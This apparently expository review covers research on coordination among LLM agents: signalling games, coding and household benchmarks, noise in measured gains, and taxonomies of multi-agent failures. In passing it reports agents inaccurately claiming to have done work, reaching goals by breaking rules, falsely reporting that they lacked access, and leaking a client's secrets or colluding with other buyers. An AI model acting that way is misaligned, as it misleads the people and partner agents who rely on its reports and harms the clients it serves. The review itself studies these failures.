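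The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and either convention earns 10 points if both players use it. Since they can't agree on one in advance, the best plan is for Alice to remove the wall and for both players to accept a safe 5 points.

In one version of the experiment, each model wrote a program covering both roles, and the researchers paired Alice from one program with Bob from another. They did the same with a second game, a small relative of the card game Hanabi, in which the first player signals a card numbered 1 or 2 by choosing A or C. Here too, both possible codes earn 10 points, and a safe option earns 8. These are the average scores:

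| Model | Cat & Dog, with its own model | Cat & Dog, with other models | Card game, with its own model | Card game, with other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.54 | −3.03 | 9.67 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | −1.63 | 10.00 | 9.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.33 | 0.68 | 10.00 | 9.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.33 | 0.26 | 8.00 | 8.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.50 | 1.20 | 10.00 | 9.71 |

Abrahamsson and colleagues summarise this study as showing that agents coordinate well with copies of their own model but poorly with others, which fits only some of the results. In Cat & Dog, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with their own copies than with other models, by more than 11 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse. Each same-model figure comes from only three pairings of programs, so it could easily change with more. In the card game, the choice of partner hardly mattered.

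The labels explain the contrast between the games. A comes before C and 1 comes before 2, so models from five companies nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2. Cat & Dog has no obvious order. Some programs put "cat" first and matched it with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and so matched "cat" with "off". In German, even the order of the animals changes, because *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically.

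Hayler and colleagues also had models play directly, choosing each move as it came. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", which let it coordinate with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but it turned on the light for a cat. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog" and described this as the natural convention.

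Agents coordinated worse when the researchers told them that their partner was an identical copy. This information should have helped if the agents had a stable idea of the natural convention. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. In the other cases it now turned on the light whichever animal was there, so its partner could not tell from the light which animal it was. The model behaved as if its copy would understand the signal, but did not use the signal consistently itself.

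Newer models have not clearly overcome this. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6% to 11% of trials, depending on how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did in 74% of trials at high effort, and Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions worked better than more reasoning. With that instruction, every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every game.

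The same instruction lowered scores when partners could learn from each other. Without it, in a ten-round version of the game that used shapes and levers in place of the light and the animals, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. After each round they could see whether a signal had worked and keep using it if it had, much as people do with a name for a tangram. With the instruction, both kinds of pair took the safe 5 points every round and ended with 50. The higher scores suggest that agents can build a convention without conversation, although two copies of one model may have started with the same one.

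Conversation should make different conventions less of a problem, because partners can tell each other what they mean. The mixed pairs in the basket game and the mazes could talk and often did badly anyway, so some of their trouble must have come from how they used conversation.

### From coordination to understanding

The agents with the shared store are the hardest case for inferring understanding from coordination. Each used the other's work correctly and failed without it. Few of the experiments with conversations show dependence that clearly, yet most of the agents with the store gave no sign of knowing that they had a partner. An agent's reliance on another's output therefore does not show that it understands the other agent. Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest varying what the writer can know about its readers. An experimenter could tell half of the agents that a colleague will use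 the store, and check whether those agents label their entries more clearly or save them sooner.

Statistical tests are still useful for questions that are hard to answer from a transcript. They measure what agents do, so polite or fluent messages can't inflate the result. They can show whether a group relies on particular members filling particular roles, and an experimenter could run them on the same task with and without messages to see what communication adds.

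The tests would be more convincing if they compared the original groups with agents given replayed feedback, rather than with shuffled records. In the guessing game, each agent sees only its own guesses and the feedback, so an experimenter could record one group's feedback and replay it to ten new agents whose guesses have no effect on it. The new agents would receive the same "too high" and "too low" messages as the originals but could not adapt to one another. Any synergy among them would have to come from the feedback or the model's tendencies. If the original group showed more synergy, the difference could come from agents adjusting to the rest of the group, though only through the group's total, because no agent could tell one partner from another.

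## What coordination benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Several benchmarks now score coordination. Whether a high score shows that the agents understood each other is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. It distinguishes the phenomenon researchers want to measure from the task and metric they use to measure it. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. About 78% of the papers defined their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence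 that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The term "coordination" is especially loose. It covers agents that split the work evenly, avoid interfering with each other or act at the same moment, and they can do much of this without shared understanding.

Many benchmarks don't measure coordination directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) audits benchmarks used for teams of agents on four dimensions: task success, time saved by working in parallel, quality of collaboration, and overhead such as messaging. Zhang concludes that most benchmarks report only task success, but the audit's table supports a slightly weaker claim. Of the twelve open benchmarks listed, five report only success, a sixth occasionally adds cost, and none covers all four dimensions. The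 list is one author's selection up to May 2026, and it includes many benchmarks meant for single agents. Zhang's main concern still applies more widely. A team can raise its success rate by using more computation, without its members working together any better.

A high score on a coordination benchmark is poor evidence of shared understanding if an agent that never models its partner could also do well. Such an agent would do its own part competently and send any messages the prompt requires, but never consider what its partner knows, plans or has misunderstood. Some researchers have tested agents that could not exchange messages, which is a rough substitute for testing this kind of agent.

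### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each receive a description of a different feature to add to the same code. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the researchers' own implementations conflicted. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, which its partner can't see, and can take up to 100 actions. The agents can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

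As a solo baseline, the researchers gave one agent both features. These are the success rates:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two strongest models score about 25% when working together, roughly half their solo rate. Based on the exact counts, the drop from the solo rate is 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for Claude. All five models date from 2025, so the scores describe an earlier generation of coding agents.

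Part of the performance drop from solo agents to pairs comes from a restriction that few real teams face. A solo agent can run the program with both features in place and fix whatever breaks, but in a pair, neither agent can run the combined program until the task is over. One pair's merged code crashed as soon as it was loaded because two files each needed the other to load first. A solo agent would have seen that error immediately. Human developers working on separate copies would normally merge and test their code before declaring it finished.

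### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

An ordinary merge reports a conflict when both agents change the same lines. Messages made conflicts less common for four of the five models. The conflict rate was 29% in runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% in the others. Conflict-free runs also contained more references to specific line numbers, about 33 compared with 23 in runs with conflicts. But agents that could communicate completed no more tasks than agents that couldn't, and they used up to a fifth of their actions on communication.

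Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial from semantic coordination. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. This explanation is plausible, but two features of the study also contributed to the result.

The way CooperBench merges code hides a benefit of messages between agents. If the result of an ordinary merge fails the tests, the program merges again and keeps both agents' versions of any conflicting lines. If that also fails, a small language model resolves the conflict. Messages helped the two strongest models produce code that passed after the ordinary merge alone. GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, and Claude pairs passed 16.7% and 12.3%. The later steps then recovered more of the work of the pairs without messages, and the advantage disappeared.

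The other factor is the prompt, which instructed agents to specify exact file paths and line numbers, divide files into sections that didn't overlap, and send a final status update. It had no comparable instruction to agree on how the features should behave. If agents talked mostly about lines, they did so partly because of the prompt.

### Which failures are misunderstandings

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

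- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. They call this a failure of expectation.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that its partner had no way to check.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent gave vague information or didn't answer a question.

With only 50 runs, the true figure for the largest group could plausibly be from 29% to 56%, so the ranking of the causes is uncertain.

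The communication failures are failures of grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense. In one run, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, but both agents kept working. The question had a presentation phase but no acceptance phase, so the agent that asked it had no evidence that its partner had understood it.

An agent can break a commitment without misunderstanding its partner. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported, with a tick, that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. This agent may simply have made a mistake in its work or its report. Its partner did misunderstand the situation, because it believed the check had been added and couldn't inspect the code to find out otherwise.

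Failures of expectation look most like failures to model a partner, but some may have other causes. Khatua and colleagues link these failures to duplicated work and silent overwriting. In their example of duplicated work, an agent warned its partner that there would be a conflict if they both added the same section. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, so it evidently knew what the first agent was doing, but it got that part wrong. In an example of overwriting, an agent misunderstood how merging works. It rewrote a block of code and predicted that the merge would combine both agents' changes cleanly, but the merge dropped the partner's functions without reporting a conflict.

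One case that the researchers describe at length is easier to classify. Two agents had to extend a function that groups items by some attribute, such as users by city. The first had to add an option, meant to be off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words and agreed on the lines to edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy, but its status message then listed the first agent's option as on by default instead of off.

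Khatua and colleagues write that the agents never discussed this value. But the second agent's message contained the wrong value, and the first agent, whose feature it was, didn't correct it. The second agent had in effect demonstrated how it understood the option, which is strong evidence on Clark and Schaefer's scale. The demonstration revealed an error, so the failure was in repair. The first Grok 3 agent in the maze did something similar when it accepted a report that contradicted its own map.

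Khatua and colleagues also suggest that training makes agents reluctant to believe a partner. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible with unknown users but unhelpful when they can't see a partner's work. They did not test this hypothesis.

### What the successful pairs did

In some successful runs, the agents divided up roles, reserved blocks of lines for each other, or chose between competing plans before they started. The researchers call these patterns rare and unprompted, although the prompt required agents to divide files by line ranges.

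When agents divided roles successfully, both confirmed the arrangement. A one-sided announcement is easy to miss, especially when the partner is busy with something else. In the negotiations, one agent offered its partner a choice between complete plans that specified what both agents would do, so a short reply was enough to settle everything. This is close to what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs meant by least collaborative effort, because one partner does more work at the start so that both do less overall.

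An agent that never modelled its partner could still match the scores in the table, since pairs that couldn't exchange messages scored just as well. A future model might raise its score by making small, tidy edits that merge easily with any partner's work. The difference between its scores with and without messages would be better evidence of coordination than either score alone.

### Playing well and answering well

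LLM-Coordination (Agashe, Fan et al., 2025) tests models separately on playing cooperative games with a partner and on answering questions about situations in those games. The four games include the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. The 198 multiple-choice questions cover the state of the game, the partner's beliefs and intentions, and the best joint plan. The GPT-4-generation models tested played well when the right move depended mainly on visible facts and worse when it depended on what the partner believed.

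In Overcooked, an agent that sees an empty pot and fills it can score well without reasoning much about its partner. Hanabi is a stricter test because players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint. Theory-of-mind questions test that ability more directly than either game, but an agent that answers them correctly may not use what it knows when it acts.

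### A world that needs several hands

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some targets need two or three agents to act on them in the same step. Others need a handover, in which one agent begins a job and another finishes it within a short time. Each game assigns these requirements to targets at random, so agents can't memorise which targets have them.

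Across 13 models, teams of identical agents averaged about 6% of the attainable reward. Humans and agents trained on the game also scored far below the maximum. Three of the researchers played the hardest setting for up to two hours and reached 22%, using only 455 of the 10,000 available steps. Agents trained on the game for a billion steps reached 15%, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro with no training on the game.

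The benchmark's main strength is scoring coordination separately from everything else. In the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the ordinary reward and 4.2% of the coordination reward, while the much smaller Gemma 4 26B earned 5.9% and 9.5%. A single total would have put GPT-5.4 ahead and hidden its weaker coordination.

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its ordinary score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, and its ordinary score rose slightly. With these models, an agent that ignored its partner's messages would therefore probably score poorly on coordination.

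Agents can still succeed without much understanding of their partners. The game shows agents which targets need help, so an agent that finds a half-finished job may be able to complete it without knowing who began it, much like the agents that read each other's entries in the shared store. When Gemma 4 31B received the ordinary rules but not the coordination rules and cues, it scored only 0.7% on coordination. Simultaneous actions are harder, because agents have to agree on a target and a time. On the strictest of these, Gemini earned 18% of the reward and no other language model earned more than 9%. Even here, agents could succeed by having one give orders and the others obey.

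If a test measures coordination, scores should fall when coordination gets harder. The trained agents' scores fell from 21% in the easiest setting to 15% in the hardest, but the average for language models stayed at about 6%. Tessera and colleagues take this to mean that most of the language models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to affect their scores. Small differences between the weaker models are therefore hard to interpret.

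All six teams of different models scored lower on coordination than the same models did in teams of their own copies, by 3.3 points on average. The ordinary score rose by 1.1 points. This fits the results of mixed pairs in the basket game.

### Four scores for household work

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, tried to measure different kinds of coordination separately. The benchmark has 897 simulated household tasks, and each one calls mainly for one of four things:

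- Task allocation is about sharing out independent jobs. The score is the reference completion time divided by the team's actual time, up to a maximum of 1.
- Sequential ordering is about doing things in the right order, such as closing a cabinet only once everything is inside. The score is 1 − (violations ÷ relevant operations), and any illegal action halves it.
- Mutual exclusion is about sharing a tool, such as the only knife. The score is (1 − collisions ÷ attempts to use the tool) × (reference time ÷ steps taken), with the second factor capped at 1.
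- Handoff is about passing objects along by way of a table or container. The score is 1 − (overflows + waits at an empty table) ÷ successful handoffs, with a minimum of 0.

Suppose two agents try to use the knife five times, collide once, and take 12 steps to finish a job that needs 9. Their mutual-exclusion score is (1 − 1/5) × 9/12, or 0.6.

When the researchers applied all four formulas to the 897 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlations between the scores lay between −0.10 and 0.16. They conclude that the four kinds of coordination are largely distinct. But GPT-5.6 Sol averaged at least 0.96 on the tasks for three of the four kinds, and scores that vary so little can hardly correlate with anything. Across all eleven models in the study, the average scores for ordering, mutual exclusion and handoff correlate at between 0.67 and 0.82, so a model that is good at one tends to be good at the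 others. Task allocation does not follow this pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best allocation score, 0.91, but completed none of the handoff tasks.

The bigger problem for studying shared understanding is that these results come from a single planner. One model saw what every agent saw and chose all their actions, so it had no partner to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.8% of tasks this way. On a subset of 240 tasks, the researchers also let each agent plan for itself. Average success for four models was 48.0% with the single planner, 39.6% with separate agents that could broadcast messages, and 36.7% with separate agents that could not.

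Some of the scores can also be high when teams get almost nothing done. Cosmos3-Nano-16B completed 1.7% of the mutual-exclusion tasks but scored 0.86 for mutual exclusion. The formula gives a perfect score to a team that reaches for the knife once, without a collision, and soon stops. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't depend on finishing the task and recommend reading them alongside success. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1% of tasks but followed a legal plan in only 47.2%, so it must sometimes have reached the goal by breaking the rules.

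### Counting useful actions

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang et al., 2026) places teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game and gives them 100 tasks. In one task, a team has to make a magic staff. The lumberjack supplies logs, the woodworker turns them into sticks, and the wizard adds a bead. Agents can't see each other's observations or past actions, so they have to coordinate through chat.

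Apart from success, the researchers measure how much of a team's effort contributed to the result:

score = actions that contributed to success ÷ all actions by all agents

GPT-4.1 starts from the action that completed the task and works backwards one round at a time, marking any earlier action that helped. In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 0.44. A person checked 84 of these judgements and agreed with 69.

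Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 0.320, but this figure largely reflects its success rate, because Shu and colleagues set the score to zero whenever the team failed, and Gemini's teams failed 48% of the time. They take the average to mean that less than a third of Gemini's actions were useful, but in successful runs its average was 0.609. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded less often (45% against 52%) but wasted less when it did succeed, with an average of 0.653.

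An agent could score well on this measure without ever considering its partners. A lumberjack that hands over logs because its instructions describe that role contributes just as much as one that has worked out what the woodworker is missing. Checking with a partner may even lower the score, because an extra message always increases the total number of actions but counts as a contribution only if GPT-4.1 labels it as helpful.

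Errors in the chat come closer to measuring shared understanding. Shu and colleagues found 61 of them in Gemini's messages. The largest group, with 23, were stale or redundant messages, as when an agent asked about the sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. Another ten were mix-ups over roles, including requests to the wrong agent. The researchers suspect that agents send stale messages because they are wrong about what the others are doing. In the staff example, the question shows a failure of understanding only if someone had told the sender that the staff was made. Otherwise the question was sensible, and the fault lay with whoever failed to pass on the news.

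### Taking the messages away

Four of these benchmarks include a comparison with agents that can't talk:

| Benchmark | Model | What the score counts | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench | GPT-5 | Tasks passed | 28% | 28% |
| CoCoBench | Average of four models | Tasks completed | 39.6% | 36.7% |
| ALEM, hardest setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coordination reward | 17.5% | 5.3% |
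| AgentWorld | Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed | 52.0% | 22.9% |

(The AgentWorld figure without messages seems to come from a subset of 35 tasks. Teams with messages solved 54.3% of such a subset, so the comparison is still fair.)

A high score on ALEM or AgentWorld is better evidence of coordination through conversation than one on the other two, because it shows at least that agents acted on the messages they received. But a message can be useful even if neither agent knows much about the other. For example, the order "mine the rock at step 12" works with any partner that obeys it. The household tasks of Juneja and colleagues are a stricter test of what agents know about each other.

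AgentWorld's solo baseline also shows how easily a benchmark can reward a team for having more agents. A single agent with everyone's roles and equipment solved 28.6% of tasks, about half as many as a team, whereas in CooperBench one agent did far better than two. AgentWorld limits the number of rounds and gives each agent one action per round, so a team of ten can take ten times as many actions as a single agent. Some of the team's advantage probably comes from these extra actions rather than from understanding or even communication.

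### How large a difference has to be

Even a well-chosen comparison is uninformative if the scores would have differed anyway. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. They originally set out to test ways of passing on lessons from failed attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 100 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model also plays the customer. After each failure, a program saved the last few actions. In one condition, agents received a summary of these failures at the start of their next attempt. In another, a program added a warning to the result whenever an agent repeated a failed action. In the third, agents received neither.

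On the first attempt at each task, the store was empty, so neither method could have any effect. The researchers could therefore treat any difference between the conditions on first attempts as noise. They used a paired design, comparing the same task under two conditions and counting the tasks that only one of them solved:

gap = (tasks solved only under A − tasks solved only under B) ÷ all tasks

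In the first run of 100 tasks, the agents without help solved 21 that the agents with the warning system failed, and failed 11 that the others solved. The gap was 10 percentage points, although the warning system had done nothing. In a second run of all 100 tasks, the gap was zero. Another pair of conditions differed by 18 points in the first run, which looked statistically significant even after correction for multiple tests, but by 3 points in the opposite direction in the second. The model ran at its least random setting throughout, but small differences in the simulated customer's first message were enough to make the conversations diverge.

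Over both runs, the cleanest comparison gave a gap of 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy listed ten published gains from multi-agent methods and found that seven were smaller than 12 points. This does not show that those seven gains are noise, because the ten figures come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and measures, including one that scored the similarity of texts. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy describe the comparison as only an illustration.

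The 12-point "floor" is the upper end of an interval for 200 pairs of attempts, and it would shrink if the researchers ran more pairs. A gain of 6 points over several thousand tasks could be reliable. The threshold also depends on the setting. In smaller tests of 30 tasks each, Haiku showed no gaps on airline tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed gaps of up to 20 points on retail tasks.

Their estimates of how many tasks an experiment needs are easier to apply elsewhere. For success rates near 50% and a similar amount of noise, reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about 250 paired tasks, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,000. By that standard, CooperBench's 652 tasks are more than enough to establish GPT-5's 20-point drop, but too few to tell whether messages changed its success rate by a point or two. In AgentWorld, success falls by about 30 points without messages, which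 is a large enough difference to trust even on 35 tasks.

In AgentWorld, teams that couldn't talk solved 22.9% of tasks without a plan and 17.6% with one written by people, a difference of only about two tasks on a subset of this size. Shu and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that agents with a fixed plan get stuck when they can't check on their teammates or revise it.

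## Records of failure in multi-agent systems

A success rate shows how often a team fails, but not where a run went wrong. A run scores zero whether an agent failed to share information or the server was down. To tell such cases apart, researchers read the trace, the full record of a run with each agent's messages and actions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the agent that handled a phone app had information about the username format required for login. It did not send this information to its supervisor, and the supervisor did not request it. After several failed logins, the supervisor stopped without completing the task.

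Scores can show whether a pattern in the messages made any difference. A reader of traces has to guess, because a trace contains only what happened and not how the run would have gone otherwise. In CooperBench, pairs of agents that couldn't talk passed about as many tasks as pairs that could, even though the traces show agents exchanging plans and line numbers, which a reader would expect to help.

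### Fourteen failure modes

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces. Human experts read them without a fixed list of categories and built up MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from the failures they found. To test whether different people would apply the categories in the same way, annotators labelled the same traces separately. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

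kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction is needed because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always answered "absent" would usually agree. If annotators agree on 95% of labels and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. The annotators' actual kappa was also 0.88, which is high but comes from only 15 traces.

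OpenAI's o1 then labelled the rest, after its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.77. The full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents. According to Ishfaq and Melo, the models behind the agents include GPT-4o and members of the Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama families. All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

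MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. Problems of system design make up about 44% of the labelled failures, and include agents that repeat finished steps (15.7%) or don't recognise when to stop (12.4%). Poor checking of results makes up about 24%. The remaining 32% is inter-agent misalignment, which has six modes:

| Mode | What happens | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
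| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue starts over without good reason and loses progress | 2.2% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what a partner has told it | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something its partner needs | 0.85% |

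Only three failure modes in the group clearly suggest missing common ground: failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information. Together they account for just under 10% of all labelled failures, less than a third of the group. In the largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, an agent decides on one thing and does another, which can also happen when it works alone. A conversation reset is mostly a design fault, although it can erase common ground the agents had built. Derailment could come from a misunderstanding or from one agent losing track by itself.

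The figure for withholding is probably too low. To apply that label, a judge has to notice from an ordinary trace that an agent had a fact, that its partner lacked it and that the fact mattered, which is hard to do. In hidden-profile tasks, where the experimenter knows who holds what, unshared facts are a major cause of failure. The labels also overlap. The phone run, for example, can be labelled as withholding by one agent or as failing to ask by the other.

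Some failures are unrelated to what agents know about each other. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework that requires a model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. When AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for 22% to 57% of the failures, depending on the test. A stricter program or a better prompt might fix these errors without changing how the agents communicate.

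The shares also depend on which runs are in the collection. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of MAST, based on just over 200 traces, in which inter-agent misalignment made up 37% of failures. The share could easily change again with different frameworks, tasks and models.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better message formats won't be enough to fix the inter-agent failures, because agents need deeper "social reasoning" about what their partners know and need. The phone run fits this view, since the supervisor had repeated evidence of a login problem and never asked what the app required. But a designer could also have prevented the failure by copying the app's instructions into the supervisor's input, so we can't tell from the trace alone which remedy the system needed.

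### Debates and agents with separate owners

Two taxonomies from October 2026 cover different kinds of team. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The agents ran on open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano summarised and tagged the failures, and the researchers used models and their own judgement to sort the tags into six categories, which cover reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination and the use of evidence.

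Annotators checked the result on 200 failed debates. They first described what had gone wrong without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels. Hiding the taxonomy made the test useful, because annotators who already have a list of errors tend to find the ones on it.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people or organisations and keep their files and instructions private. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs in areas such as law, customer records and contract negotiation. The agents used Grok 4.6, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra), so the evidence is much more current than MAST's. Its taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four categories: discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency, verification,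 and conduct.

"Grounding" here means maintaining a shared understanding of what each side holds and has put on record, which is close to Clark's meaning. In one legal case, an agent's final report listed an expert's statement as "not provided" although a colleague had it and nobody had asked for it. In another, an agent asked a colleague to analyse documents that only the agent held. The colleague successfully repaired the misunderstanding by replying that the files were "probably on your machine". Other colleagues in that position wrote something based on their instructions without mentioning that they had no files.

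In negotiations, both sides had to file matching records. Pairs that succeeded tended to write out the terms before filing so that the other side could compare them, which is a demonstration in Clark and Schaefer's sense.

The taxonomies overlap most in these areas:

| What goes wrong | MAST | Debates | Agents with separate owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent doesn't seek what a partner has | Failure to ask for clarification | – | Lead agent contacts nobody, or reports a file as missing without asking |
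| An agent doesn't use what a partner sent | Ignored other agent's input | Correction ignored | Delegation without integration |
| The team finishes too early | Premature termination | Premature consensus | Filing with a request outstanding |
| Nobody checks a claim or result | No or incomplete verification | Evidence goes unchallenged | No re-check |

The matches are rough. Premature termination in MAST means stopping before the work is complete, whereas agents in a debate can reach a premature consensus and keep talking for several more rounds. Debates have no entry in the top row, probably because the agents all see the same question and exchange full answers. The conduct category, which covers behavior such as leaking a client's secrets or colluding with other buyers, has no close counterpart in MAST, where all the agents work for the same user.

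All three studies found that agents check too little. The strongest result comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues, who studied the newest models and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test a partner's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted claims about files and access. One agent reported that it had no web access because its usual browser was off, although it could have fetched pages through a command line. The researchers say such a false report can spread through the team and discourage any agent from trying again.

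### Labels assigned after the fact

A list of the faults in failed runs shows what caused the failures only if the same faults are rarer in successful runs. Pitre and colleagues tested this with 500 debates that ended correctly. A model labelled these without being told the outcome, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. After adjusting for the mix of questions, the researchers could compare how often each type of error occurred:

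| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, so a list drawn only from failures would have made these errors look more important than they were. The researchers conclude that successful debates differ mainly in that the agents recover from their mistakes.

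Part of that difference follows from what the labels mean. If a debate contains a mistake and ends with the wrong answer, the agents have almost by definition failed to recover. A wrong framing must last to count as "persistent", so it is likely to be present at the end. The comparison is also uneven because the labels for failed debates came from a process that prompted a model to summarise the failure. The equal rates for reasoning and evidence suggest that this process didn't inflate every category, but it could have inflated those that depend on how the debate ended.

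Models also miss faults. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for faults at each step of 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from MAST. When people audited a sample, they found 21 faults the model had missed, in 11 traces. Both annotators independently caught only five of the 21, so the human labels were incomplete too. A kappa of 0.77 or 0.88 measures whether two readers apply the same label, so it doesn't reveal faults that both may have overlooked.

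Even a correct label describes only what an agent did, and the same behaviour can have several causes. This is why Ishfaq and Melo could use so few of the MAST runs labelled as inter-agent misalignment. An agent that reports a file as missing may have forgotten to ask for it, believed that no other agent had it, or lied. Shekkizhar and colleagues narrowed down the possible causes by comparing what agents wrote with logs of what each had opened, received and saved. The logs can show that another agent had the file, but not what the reporting agent believed.

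### Groups of Claude agents

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing the group's task themselves and measuring something specific. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments of this kind. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Every group consisted of copies of one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview.

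Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the group merged into the main version, and how much each agent worked on files that others had written. An agent's code-sharing score for one file is the fraction that other agents wrote. Its overall score is the average across files, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote a larger share of the code. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its scores for the two files are 0.1 and 0.9, and its overall score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18.

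With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Telling agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

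All the groups produced bad games. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had mostly reduced their need to coordinate, though the merge rate alone would have suggested that they had learned to do it. Reducing the need is often good engineering, but we can infer little from it about whether the agents understood each other. Sonnet 5's result is better evidence, though agents can edit the same file with ordinary programming tools and very little knowledge of who else is working on it.

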